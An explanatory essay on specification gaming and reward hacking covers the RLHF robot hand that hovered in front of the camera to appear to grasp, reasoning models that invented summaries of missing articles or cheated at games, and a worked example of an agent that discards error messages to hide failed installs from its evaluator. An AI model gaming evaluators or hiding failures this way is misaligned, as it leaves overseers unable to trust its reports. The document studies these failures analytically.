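# When Trained Systems Exploit What Their Evaluators Cannot See: Specification Gaming Without Modelled Intent

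## How selection can favour behaviour that misleads a judge

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without doing what the objective's designers intended. It occurs in computer systems that improve by trial and error under a score, including game-playing programs, simulated robots, evolved software and language models. Sometimes the score is high because the judge is mistaken about what the system did. Ordinary training methods can produce such misleading behaviour even in a system that has no notion of a judge, because of how those methods use the score. Observers tend to say that the system "tricked" its judge, but that word suggests a plan the system may not have.

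### Policies, rewards and evaluators

In reinforcement learning, a system observes a situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. The evaluator is whatever supplies the reward, which may be a person watching a video, a set of tests that run a program, a formula written in advance, or a second trained model.

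Designers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they use a proxy reward, which is based on something easier to measure. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from. Developers commonly reward the in-game score instead, which also rises when the player kills monsters or picks up gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters.

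Evaluators also have blind spots, which are differences in what the learner did that the evaluator cannot see or does not check. A single camera cannot record what happens behind an object in the frame, and a set of tests does not check inputs that nobody thought to include.

### The update rule

OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a teaching page from the company behind ChatGPT, describes the central idea of a large family of training methods: raise the probability of actions that led to a higher return and lower the probability of the others. The simplest member of the family, REINFORCE, does this in one line. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it in a form that, without a factor for discounting later steps, reads:

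$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, of which a large neural network has billions, and the arrow means that new values replace the old. $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken, $a$, in the situation $s$. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that the same action becomes more likely in the same situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a small constant that scales the change. $G$ is the return, the total reward from that step to the end of the attempt. When $G$ is negative, $\theta$ changes in the opposite direction and the action becomes less likely, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out.

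The evaluator contributes only the number $G$, and the reason for that number appears nowhere in the line. We can write $G = V + E$, where $V$ is the score the behaviour deserved and $E$ is the evaluator's error. Both terms multiply the same gradient, so a point of mistaken approval strengthens an action as much as a point of deserved approval.

A small example shows where this leads. Dharna and colleagues imagine a household robot that earns reward for minimising visible clutter and therefore stuffs things under tables. Let the evaluator grade a photograph of the room, 1 for tidy and 0 for untidy. Early in training the robot is clumsy, and putting things where they belong works one time in five, for an average score of 0.2. Shoving them under the table works nine times in ten and averages 0.9, though it deserves nothing. Let $p$ be the probability of shoving, and let one adjustable number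 control the choice through the usual S-shaped logistic curve. The average update to that number is then

$$\alpha \, p(1-p)\,(0.9 - 0.2)$$

which is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1. Round after round, shoving becomes more common. No term in the expression stands for the camera, the person looking at the photograph, or what that person believes about the toys.

The expression also shows when the argument fails. If $p$ is zero, the update is zero, so the robot has to shove something under the table by accident before training can strengthen the habit. Only the difference between the two scores matters. An evaluator who adds half a point to every photograph changes nothing on average, and for the same reason practitioners can subtract a baseline from $G$ to reduce noise. Errors steer the policy when they favour one behaviour over another, as a blind spot does. A robot that became very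 good at tidying, with an average score above 0.9, would drift back towards tidying. It is unlikely to become that good, though, because a robot that nearly always shoves gets very little practice at anything else.

Evolutionary methods produce the same result without any gradient. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how these methods copy a population of programs or simulated bodies, vary the copies at random, and let those with the best scores on a "fitness function" leave the most offspring. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve walking creatures this way, using average ground speed over ten simulated seconds as the measure of fitness. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling was fast enough to score well and so those creatures reproduced. From here on, "selection" means any process that keeps or strengthens behaviour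 because it scored well, whether by breeding or by the update rule above.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies language models trained with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. When half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, acceptance rose during training while correctness fell. When only a tenth were wrong, both rose for as long as the experimenters recorded them, so a faulty checker does not always ruin training. The experimenters also took one training record and applied three different rules for which of the accepted answers were correct. The rules gave different histories of correctness, and nothing the checker had observed could show which history was true.

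In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model learned to explain decisions by citing the features that mattered. With an exact reward, its score on unseen cases rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Some other runs rewarded the model when the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. In those runs, the model began padding its lists, because a long enough list is trivially sufficient. In one case it cited eight features where three were enough. The explanations did not get noticeably longer in words, and the distortion was limited to adding unnecessary features, which the reward did not penalise.

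*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper by Joar Skalse and colleagues, defines a proxy as hackable with respect to the true reward if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. It proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards that rank policies differently are always hackable unless one of them is constant and therefore useless for training. The theorem does not establish that training will find the harmful change of policy. For finite sets of policies, the paper also shows that unhackable, non-trivial pairs of rewards always exist.

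### Gaming in plain view and gaming by misjudgement

*Specification gaming*, by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind (2020), gives the standard definition of the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In its opening example, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block upside down instead.

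The most famous case is a boat in the game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the boat raced. The boat instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It scored about 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course.

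The boat hit every target it got points for, and anyone watching could see that it was not racing. People had made the mistake earlier, when they chose target hits as the measure of racing. The same is true of the flipped Lego block, whose bottom face really was in the air, and of a StarCraft II team that Dharna and colleagues describe. The team was rewarded for damaging enemy shields, so it let the shields regenerate and then damaged them again.

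A simulated robot hand, by contrast, hovered between the camera and an object so that the people rating it thought they saw a grasp, which means the score rested on a factual error. A rough test is whether the score would change if the evaluator knew every fact about what happened. The hand would lose its approval, but the CoastRunners boat would keep its points. Only gaming by misjudgement raises the question of deception, because only there does a person form a false belief or a checking program return a false verdict. The discussion from here on therefore leaves out CoastRunners and similar cases.

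The test is harder to apply to automated evaluators, since a formula has no wider view for anyone to correct. We have to ask what the score is supposed to measure. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a model that answered questions about charts and was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold while its accuracy rose 1.1-fold. The score measured format correctly, so this case is closer to the boat. A harder case is a model that answers a science question by trying candidate answers until one fits. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that training on final answers encourages this, because the objective does not distinguish correct answers the model derived from those it found by searching. The verdict "correct answer" is true, but a reader who takes it as proof that the model can do the derivation has drawn a false conclusion.

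Dharna and colleagues divide the field differently, into flaws in the reward and gaps in the training environment, and they call the boundary fuzzy. They sort cases by what the engineers have to repair, which puts the boat and the robot hand in the same group. That may be sensible for repair, but it obscures the difference that matters for deception.

### What modelled intent would require

An evaluator's false belief can benefit a learner that never aimed at it. To say that the learner did aim at it is to claim three things:

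1. The learner represents what the evaluator sees or believes.
2. It acts on that representation, so that it would have acted differently had it represented the evaluator's view differently.
3. It acts as it does because of the false belief that will result.

Together these make up modelled intent, and any of them can be missing. The household robot in the worked example has none of them. It pushes things under tables out of habit, and the habit is rewarded. A more sophisticated robot might track the camera's field of view only to avoid knocking over the tripod. It would have some representation of what the judge can see, but would not use it to influence the judgement. A third might hold a washed cup up to the lens to show the judge that it is clean. That robot represents the judge's view and acts on it, but the belief it produces is true. Definitions differ on whether deception requires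 all three parts, or any of them.

The selection argument shows that misleading behaviour can arise without modelled intent, but not that modelled intent is absent in any given case. The update rule would strengthen a policy that deliberately deceived its judge just as readily as one that misled it through a chance habit, because both earn the same $G$. Dharna and colleagues write that the NetHack agents did not know their behaviour was undesirable, which is plausible for small networks trained on one game but cannot be established from the reward curve alone. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution lacks foresight and intentionality, but this describes the process and need not apply to its products, since biological evolution produced humans, who have both.

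Evidence about intent therefore has to come from somewhere other than the score. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues on two grounds that some language models cheat at games deliberately. The models acknowledge the rules and dismiss legitimate moves in their written reasoning before cheating, and once a model has cheated in a game, it almost always does so again. The repetition is weak evidence, since the boat in the lagoon also repeated its behaviour. The written reasoning is better evidence that the models knew they were breaking a rule, but a model can know that without representing what an evaluator will see and acting to mislead the evaluator.

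### How researchers compiled the record, and what it can show

Most of what we know about specification gaming in practice comes from collected anecdotes. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, published a list of 30 examples drawn from several earlier lists, with a form for submitting more. She included clear hacks and left out solutions that were merely poor. The list had grown to around 60 examples by the time of the DeepMind essay in April 2020.

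Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand reports by writing to mailing lists in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection, with the submitters as co-authors. They say researchers had until then mostly passed such stories on by word of mouth, because journals expect a report of the experiment that finally worked. The sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026), extends the search to the rest of machine learning. It has 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new and 10 from the public record. Its call for submissions asked for stories in which AI "surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour might look unsafe. The editors mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will lie or blackmail.

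These collections are good evidence that a behaviour occurs, since one well-documented case is enough to show that and many of the accounts come from the people who ran the experiment. However, some details change in retelling. In the DeepMind essay, the boat earns a "shaping reward" for hitting green blocks, which sounds like something the researchers added, while in OpenAI's original account it earns the game's ordinary score.

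These collections do not show how often such gaming happens, because the editors asked for surprises and picked the best ones, and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd occurred. The collections are also not independent of one another, since Krakovna, Lehman and Clune all co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*, and the boat and the robot hand appear both there and in the DeepMind essay. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in their field, but supporting that conclusion would require a survey of practitioners, which they also propose. Gaming by misjudgement is subject to an opposite bias as well. A case reaches a collection only after somebody has seen through it, so the collections must be missing every case in which the evaluator stayed fooled.

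*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures how often language models game a task in eight settings where they can score well by doing something unintended. In one setting, a file that should contain an article to summarise is empty, and the checker tests only the answer's format. A model games the task if it invents a summary and does not mention that the article is missing. The researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the rate of gaming rose by between 32 and 170 percent. Part of the increase may reflect greater competence, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to game them. The eight settings also mix the two kinds of gaming. The invented summary exploits a checker that does not test whether the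 article exists, whereas in a multiple-choice setting the prompt states which wrong answer will earn the most points.

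## The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, posted on 13 June 2017, describes a method, developed with DeepMind, for training an agent from people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a hand-written reward. Under the heading "Challenges", it reports that the method sometimes produced policies that "trick the evaluators", and gives one example. A robot that was supposed to grasp items instead learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen. The post adds only an animation of the behaviour and one sentence about the repair, and nearly all later accounts of the robot hand rely on this short passage.

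### Training from choices between clips

The researchers wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily put into a formula, such as a backflip. Their agent learned one from about 900 human choices, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and OpenAI says the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the training in full. It uses two neural networks. One is the policy, and the other is a reward predictor, which supplies the number that a game's score would otherwise supply. Three processes run side by side:

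1. The policy acts in the simulated world, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of short clips from that behaviour and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip.
3. The software refits the reward predictor to all the choices collected so far.

Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and the hired raters took three to five seconds on average to choose between a pair. They could also answer "tie", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data.

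Raters give only choices and the policy needs numbers, so the method requires a rule that connects the two. The researchers took theirs from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^i, a_t^i)$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, and the left-hand side is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first. The reward predictor $\hat r$ assigns a number to each step of a clip, based on what the policy observed, $o$, and what it did, $a$. $R_i$ is the sum of those numbers over clip $i$. The probability depends only on the gap between the two sums. Equal sums give 50 percent, a lead of 1 for the first clip gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings used to estimate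 the chance that one will beat the other.

Fitting the predictor means adjusting $\hat r$ until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. In symbols, the software minimises

$$-\sum \left( \mu_1 \log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu_2 \log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \right)$$

over all the recorded pairs, where $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the rater chose the first clip, the reverse if the rater chose the second, and both are one half for a tie. If people keep choosing clips of a certain kind, $\hat r$ rises for whatever those clips have in common. The policy then earns reward for it everywhere, including in the great majority of its practice that nobody watches. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes of footage, and the policy practised for about 70 hours.

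People make new comparisons throughout training. The software normally keeps three reward predictors, each fitted to a different sample of the choices, and asks people about the pairs on which the three disagree most. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post about the method, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) describe a case in which the questions stopped too early. An agent playing the table-tennis game Pong settled into hitting the ball back and forth for ever, without winning or losing a point. It had reached situations that nobody had judged, and the predictor overestimated their reward. Leike, Martic and Legg also argue that repeated feedback lets a person spot and correct undesired behaviour.

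That remedy works for Pong, where a rater who saw the endless rally could have ranked it below a winning shot. But the raters did see the robot hand hovering and preferred it, so more comparisons would have repeated the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless raters by assuming in their fitting procedure a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random. That is a reasonable way to treat slips, but the procedure cannot distinguish one-sided mistakes caused by a blind spot from a real preference.

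### One camera and no depth

A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat picture. In the simplest model, a point at sideways distance $x$, height $y$ and depth $z$ from the lens appears in the picture at

$$\left( \frac{f x}{z}, \; \frac{f y}{z} \right)$$

where $f$ is a constant of the lens. All points on a straight line from the lens share the same values of $x/z$ and $y/z$, so they land on the same spot. A hand that moves along the line between the camera and a ball therefore stays in front of the ball in the picture, and only its apparent size changes. Suppose, to invent some measurements, that the ball is 100 centimetres from the lens and the hand stops 5 centimetres short of it. The hand then looks about 5 percent larger than it would at the ball, which is hard to notice in a clip of a second or two, especially when the viewer has no idea how big a simulated hand should be.

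In a real room, people would use both eyes or move their heads to judge whether the hand was touching the ball. Neither helps with a flat clip from a fixed camera, and the hand also hides the place where its fingers would have to touch the ball.

The "can't tell" button helps only raters who know they are missing something. In one task in the 2017 paper, a pendulum could swing off the side of the screen, and Christiano and colleagues warned their raters to expect many "can't tells" there. Raters can easily notice that the pendulum is gone, but a hand in front of a ball looks like a complete grasp, so a conscientious rater who follows the paper's instruction to judge only what happens in the clip will still get it wrong. OpenAI does not report whether the people who rated the hand had the same instructions or buttons.

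Hovering was probably also much easier to find than grasping. To grasp a ball, the hand has to reach the right depth, get its fingers around the ball and close them without knocking it away. It can hover convincingly by stopping anywhere along a stretch of the line of sight. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, which released eight simulated robot tasks, describes these manipulation tasks as significantly harder than the standard simulated control tasks of the time. They differ from the task in the anecdote, so they support only the general point that handling objects is difficult to learn.

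The raters' habits may also have contributed. Christiano and colleagues found that people judging the driving game Enduro tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which helped the agent learn a task it had trouble learning by chance. Raters comparing two failed grasps would presumably have preferred the one with the hand closer to the object. But they could judge closeness only from the picture, so their choices would have trained the hand to overlap the object on the screen, with little to correct its depth.

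### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose raters compare each outcome with a plain miss, in which the hand is visibly off to one side. They prefer a true grasp to the miss in 95 percent of pairs. They prefer a hover to the miss in 90 percent, because now and then somebody notices the gap. If the miss counts as 0, the Bradley-Terry rule turns these percentages into predicted rewards by taking the logarithm of the odds:

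$$\text{grasp: } \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94 \qquad\quad \text{hover: } \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.20$$

The predictor has ranked the two correctly. Early in training, however, an attempt to grasp succeeds one time in twenty and otherwise ends in a miss, while an attempt to hover succeeds four times in five. The average rewards per attempt are

$$\text{grasp: } 0.05 \times 2.94 \approx 0.15 \qquad\quad \text{hover: } 0.80 \times 2.20 \approx 1.76$$

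Hovering earns about twelve times as much as trying to grasp, so training strengthens it. Grasping would have to succeed in about 60 percent of attempts to earn as much. More comparisons would only make the figure of 2.20 more precise.

The raters in this example are fairly good. They prefer grasps to hovers, and they sometimes notice when the hand is only hovering. Hovering still gets more reward on average because it looks nearly as convincing as a real grasp and the hand is sixteen times as likely to manage it.

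### The white lines

The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene that helped raters estimate depth. OpenAI mentions no change to the learning algorithm or the reward predictor. In the worked example, raters with good depth cues would see a hover as another miss and choose between the two at random. The logarithm of even odds is 0, so hovering would earn no reward, while trying to grasp would average 0.15 per attempt because a few attempts succeed, making it the best option. But the cues would have to work very well, because if raters still preferred the hover to the miss in just 55 percent of pairs, hovering would average 0.16 and stay slightly ahead.

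The choice of repair suggests that the fault lay in what the raters could see. OpenAI's researchers evidently thought so, since they introduce the example by warning that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. Krakovna and colleagues agree. They attribute specification gaming in general to how people specify the task, not to any flaw in the learning algorithm. They use the hand to illustrate errors in human feedback, which they treat separately from reward models that generalise poorly.

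The standard versions of the tasks in the 2017 paper subtract reward for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues had already removed this penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. The basic task stayed the same, since a robot that wastes force can still run. But grasping requires contact between hand and object, so for that task the researchers had to improve the view.

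It is less clear how well the repair worked. OpenAI writes that it "addressed this particular problem", but does not report whether the hand later grasped anything or whether the researchers restarted training. Oddly, the animation that illustrates the trick already includes the white lines. Perhaps the hand kept hovering for a while after the lines were added, or perhaps the researchers replayed the old behaviour in the new scene. Either way, the lines probably give readers of the post a clearer view of the hovering than the misled raters had.

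The repair reveals nothing about intent, since better depth cues would take the reward away from a deliberate deception and a blind habit alike.

### Gaps in the record

The 2017 paper does not contain the case, though several later writers credit it as the source. Krakovna and colleagues name it as the source of their animation, and Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) cite it for both the story and the picture in *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that mislead people. The paper covers eight simulated robot tasks, seven Atari games and three new behaviours (the backflip, running on one leg and keeping level with other cars in Enduro). The task closest to grasping is Reacher, in which a robot arm has to bring a green dot close to a red one. The version that Christiano and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference has no grasping task either, and DeepMind's post does not include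 the hand. Leon Lang, who has studied evaluators with partial views mathematically, correctly credits "the original RLHF blogpost" (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) in his essay *When your AIs deceive you*.

The misattribution matters because it makes the anecdote seem better documented than it is. The paper reports how many comparisons each task used and what happened when the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time. For the hand, OpenAI doesn't say how many training runs or comparisons it used or how often the hand hovered or grasped, and it reports no test of the same training with and without the white lines. OpenAI described the behaviour and showed a picture of it, but nobody can tell from this whether hovering was the usual result or happened in a single odd run.

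None of the accounts describes the policy's inputs or mentions whether they included the camera's position. This matters for the question of intent because a policy can hardly take account of a camera it receives no information about. OpenAI's other work from the period doesn't resolve the question, since it used both measurements and images. The backflip formula printed in the 2017 post reads the robot's height from a list of numbers, so that robot's policy received measurements, while the policy in the Atari games received images of the screen. Peng, Pinto and colleagues discuss both kinds of input in *Generalizing from simulation*, an OpenAI account of training robots in simulated worlds, and report that learning from images is about five to ten times slower.

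Suppose the hand's policy received measurements, such as joint angles and the object's position, and the camera never moved. The input would then not include the camera's position. Training would reinforce one placement of the hand relative to the object, which happened to be on the raters' line of sight. The camera would thus shape the policy's behavior without the policy needing to represent a camera. If the policy instead received the camera's images, it would have the same picture as the raters, but nothing in the picture would indicate that somebody else was judging it.

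Moving the camera between attempts would have helped to separate these possibilities, but none of the accounts mentions such a test. A hand with a fixed habit would have stayed where it was, and the new angle would have shown the gap between it and the object. If the hand had instead shifted to stay in line with the camera, it would have been responding to the view. This is necessary for modelled intent but not sufficient, because a policy could learn to line up two shapes in an image without representing anyone's beliefs about them.

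The reward predictor models which clip a person will choose, so the system could be said to contain a model of its evaluator. Amodei gave that impression in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, when he explained the method by speaking for the agent: "This is what I think the human's goal is." However, the predictor is a separate network, and during training it passes the policy only a number, as any other reward would. It also predicts choices without separately representing the rater's beliefs. It therefore can't distinguish an object in the hand from one that the rater wrongly thinks is in the hand, because both lead to the same choice.

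### From "trick" to "deceptively shape"

The retellings differ in how much intent their verbs attribute to the hand. OpenAI uses "trick" with policies as the subject. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator". Dharna and colleagues write that optimisation can lead a model to "deceptively shape what that person sees". Park and colleagues describe the hand as hovering in front of a ball and "creating the illusion of grasping".

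Park and colleagues' phrase fits the evidence best because it describes an effect on the viewer. "Trick" and "fool" are acceptable in the sense that a mirage fools a traveller, though many readers will take them to imply a purpose. "Learned to fool" is less precise, since the evidence shows only that the policy learned where to put the hand. "Deceptively shape" has the least support, because it implies that the hand was acting on the viewer's perception. So far as anyone has reported, the policy may have had no information about the viewer.

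Park and colleagues call the case deception, under a definition that does not require intent, and add that it arose without the AI being explicitly aware of the human evaluator. That is very likely true of a policy trained on one simulated task, but it too goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has published an examination of the policy. Lang is more careful in *When your AIs deceive you*, where he introduces the hand alongside similar cases and writes that the human in them is deceived "unintentionally or intentionally".

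The retellings change small facts as well as verbs. Park and colleagues state that the hand never touched the ball, which OpenAI's text does not say. Dharna and colleagues describe a person who looked at the screen and judged whether the robot was holding the object, whereas in OpenAI's account the person chose the better of two clips. This difference affects how large the raters' mistake was. A rater who says the hand is holding the ball has a false belief about a grasp, but one who prefers a hover to a wild miss may believe only that the first hand came closer, which could be true. OpenAI's word "trick" suggests that at least some raters thought they were seeing a grasp, but no one could have established this from their choices alone.

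## A software installer that hides its errors: the mathematics of partial views

Leon Lang's essay on the robot hand and similar cases accompanies a longer paper of the same name, *When your AIs deceive you*, which he wrote with Davis Foote, Stuart Russell and three others for NeurIPS 2024. The paper analyzes what ordinary RLHF can lead to when evaluators see only part of what happened, a condition called partial observability. The robot hand's raters had only a partial view, as do people who rate a ChatGPT answer without having seen the web pages it drew on.

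### The return as it looks to the evaluator

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. During an attempt the world passes through a sequence of states, and $s$ will stand for the whole sequence. The true return $G(s)$ adds up what those states are really worth to the evaluator. (The first section split a score into a deserved part $V$ and an error $E$. Here $G$ means the deserved part.)

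The evaluator sees only $O(s)$, the observations that the sequence produces. Different sequences can produce the same observations, so the evaluator has to guess which one occurred. $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability that the evaluator assigns to the sequence $s'$ after observing $o$. The return as it looks to the evaluator is an average over everything that might have happened, weighted by those probabilities:

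$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s)) \, G(s')$$

The model assumes that the human evaluator knows what every possible history is worth, averages correctly, and chooses between two clips by the Bradley-Terry rule, with some random errors. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the model.

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. When people compare two clips, the log-odds of their choice reflect the difference in $G_{\text{obs}}$ between the clips, but the software treats it as the difference in $G$. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, apart from an added constant that affects no decision. It then trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the sequences that the policy produces. The designers wanted a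 high $J(\pi)$, the same average for $G$.

### Two kinds of error and a theorem

An evaluator can think too well or too badly of a sequence, and Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A sequence that deserves 3 and looks like 5 has an overestimation error $E^+$ of 2 and an underestimation error $E^-$ of 0. A bar over the symbol, as in $\bar E^+(\pi)$, marks the average for a policy. Two definitions then compare a policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for which Lang and colleagues use the truly best one:

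- **Deceptive inflation:** $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The evaluator overestimates the policy more, and the policy looks better.
- **Overjustification:** $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The evaluator underestimates the policy less, and the policy is worse.

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gives an example of overjustification in an interview with Filan (2024), *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child told to clean the house takes a detour through the living room with the broom so that the parents can see the work going on. The parents learn that the child is cleaning, but the detour makes the cleaning take longer and interrupts their television.

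Theorem 4.5 concerns a policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$, and a policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$. If each state always produces the same observation, $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof is short. For any sequence at least one of the two errors is zero, so $E^+ - E^-$ always equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives

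$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for it. Since this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, the policy that looks best must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. If it has more overestimation, it meets the definition of deceptive inflation, since it also looks better. If it has less underestimation, it meets the definition of overjustification, since it is also worse.

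The theorem guarantees at least one of these failures, but not necessarily the misleading one. A policy can overjustify without inflating anything, which leaves the evaluator better informed but with a worse result. The theorem applies only when the policy that looks best to the evaluator isn't actually the best, which depends on the task and on the evaluator's beliefs.

### The installer

In the paper's main example, an agent types commands into a computer and an evaluator reads only the log. The agent has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on such cards. Installing the drivers always works and is worth 1. Installing CUDA afterwards works with probability $p$. A success is worth 10 and a failure is worth $-5$.

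The agent can stop after installing the drivers, or it can go on to install CUDA. The normal CUDA installation logs both successes and failures. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that only successes appear in the log. The evaluator counts an extra penalty $r$ against hidden failures.

Suppose the log confirms the drivers and does not mention CUDA. Either the agent stopped there, which is worth 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, which is worth $1 - 5 - r$. The evaluator gives the second explanation a probability of $p_{\text{hide}}$, which measures suspicion. The log therefore looks as if it is worth

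$$(1 - p_{\text{hide}}) \cdot 1 + p_{\text{hide}} \cdot (-4 - r) = 1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r)$$

An openly logged failure looks exactly as bad as it is, at $-4$. Hiding errors pays whenever the silent log looks better than that:

$$1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r) > -4 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

The chance of success does not affect the threshold, because the two ways of installing differ only when the installation fails. With a penalty of 1, an evaluator has to be more than about 83 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure before open logging earns more. The threshold falls to 50 percent with a penalty of 5 and to 20 percent with a penalty of 20, so an evaluator who penalizes hidden failures more heavily can discourage them with less suspicion.

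The following table gives the averages when installation succeeds half the time, the penalty is 1, and the evaluator thinks a hidden failure has a 50% chance.

| After the drivers, the agent | True average $J$ | Apparent average $J_{\text{obs}}$ | $\bar E^+$ | $\bar E^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| installs CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

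Normal logging is truly the best policy, but discarding errors looks best to the evaluator, so RLHF selects that policy. This is deceptive inflation without overjustification. After a hidden failure, the evaluator values the attempt at −2, knowing that it may well have gone wrong, but an error message would have lowered that value to −4.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the general result as a bound. The policy that looks best to the evaluator must gain at least as much from the evaluator's error as it loses in true return. In the table, the installer gains 1.5 from error and loses 0.5 in true return.

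More suspicion from the evaluator does not always help. If CUDA installs successfully less than one time in three, trying is not worth the risk and the best policy is to stop after the drivers. But stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while trying with errors discarded produces either the same log or a visible success. Trying this way therefore appears to earn a higher average reward, by $p\,(10 + p_{\text{hide}}(5+r))$, which is positive for any level of suspicion, so ordinary RLHF cannot find the best policy here.

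Suppose an installation succeeds one time in ten, the penalty is 1, and the evaluator is 90 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4. Installing with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. Discarding errors appears slightly worse, at −2.86. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, and the log shows that it hid nothing. This is overjustification on its own, since the evaluator makes no error about the behaviour the agent chooses. Filan points out that designers who worry about what their system is doing might welcome such behaviour despite its lower true value.

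### Testing the thresholds

Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by computer. They fixed the chance of success at one half and varied the penalty and the suspicion. For each combination, they fitted a reward model to a simulated evaluator's choices and calculated the best policy under that model. The best policy switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

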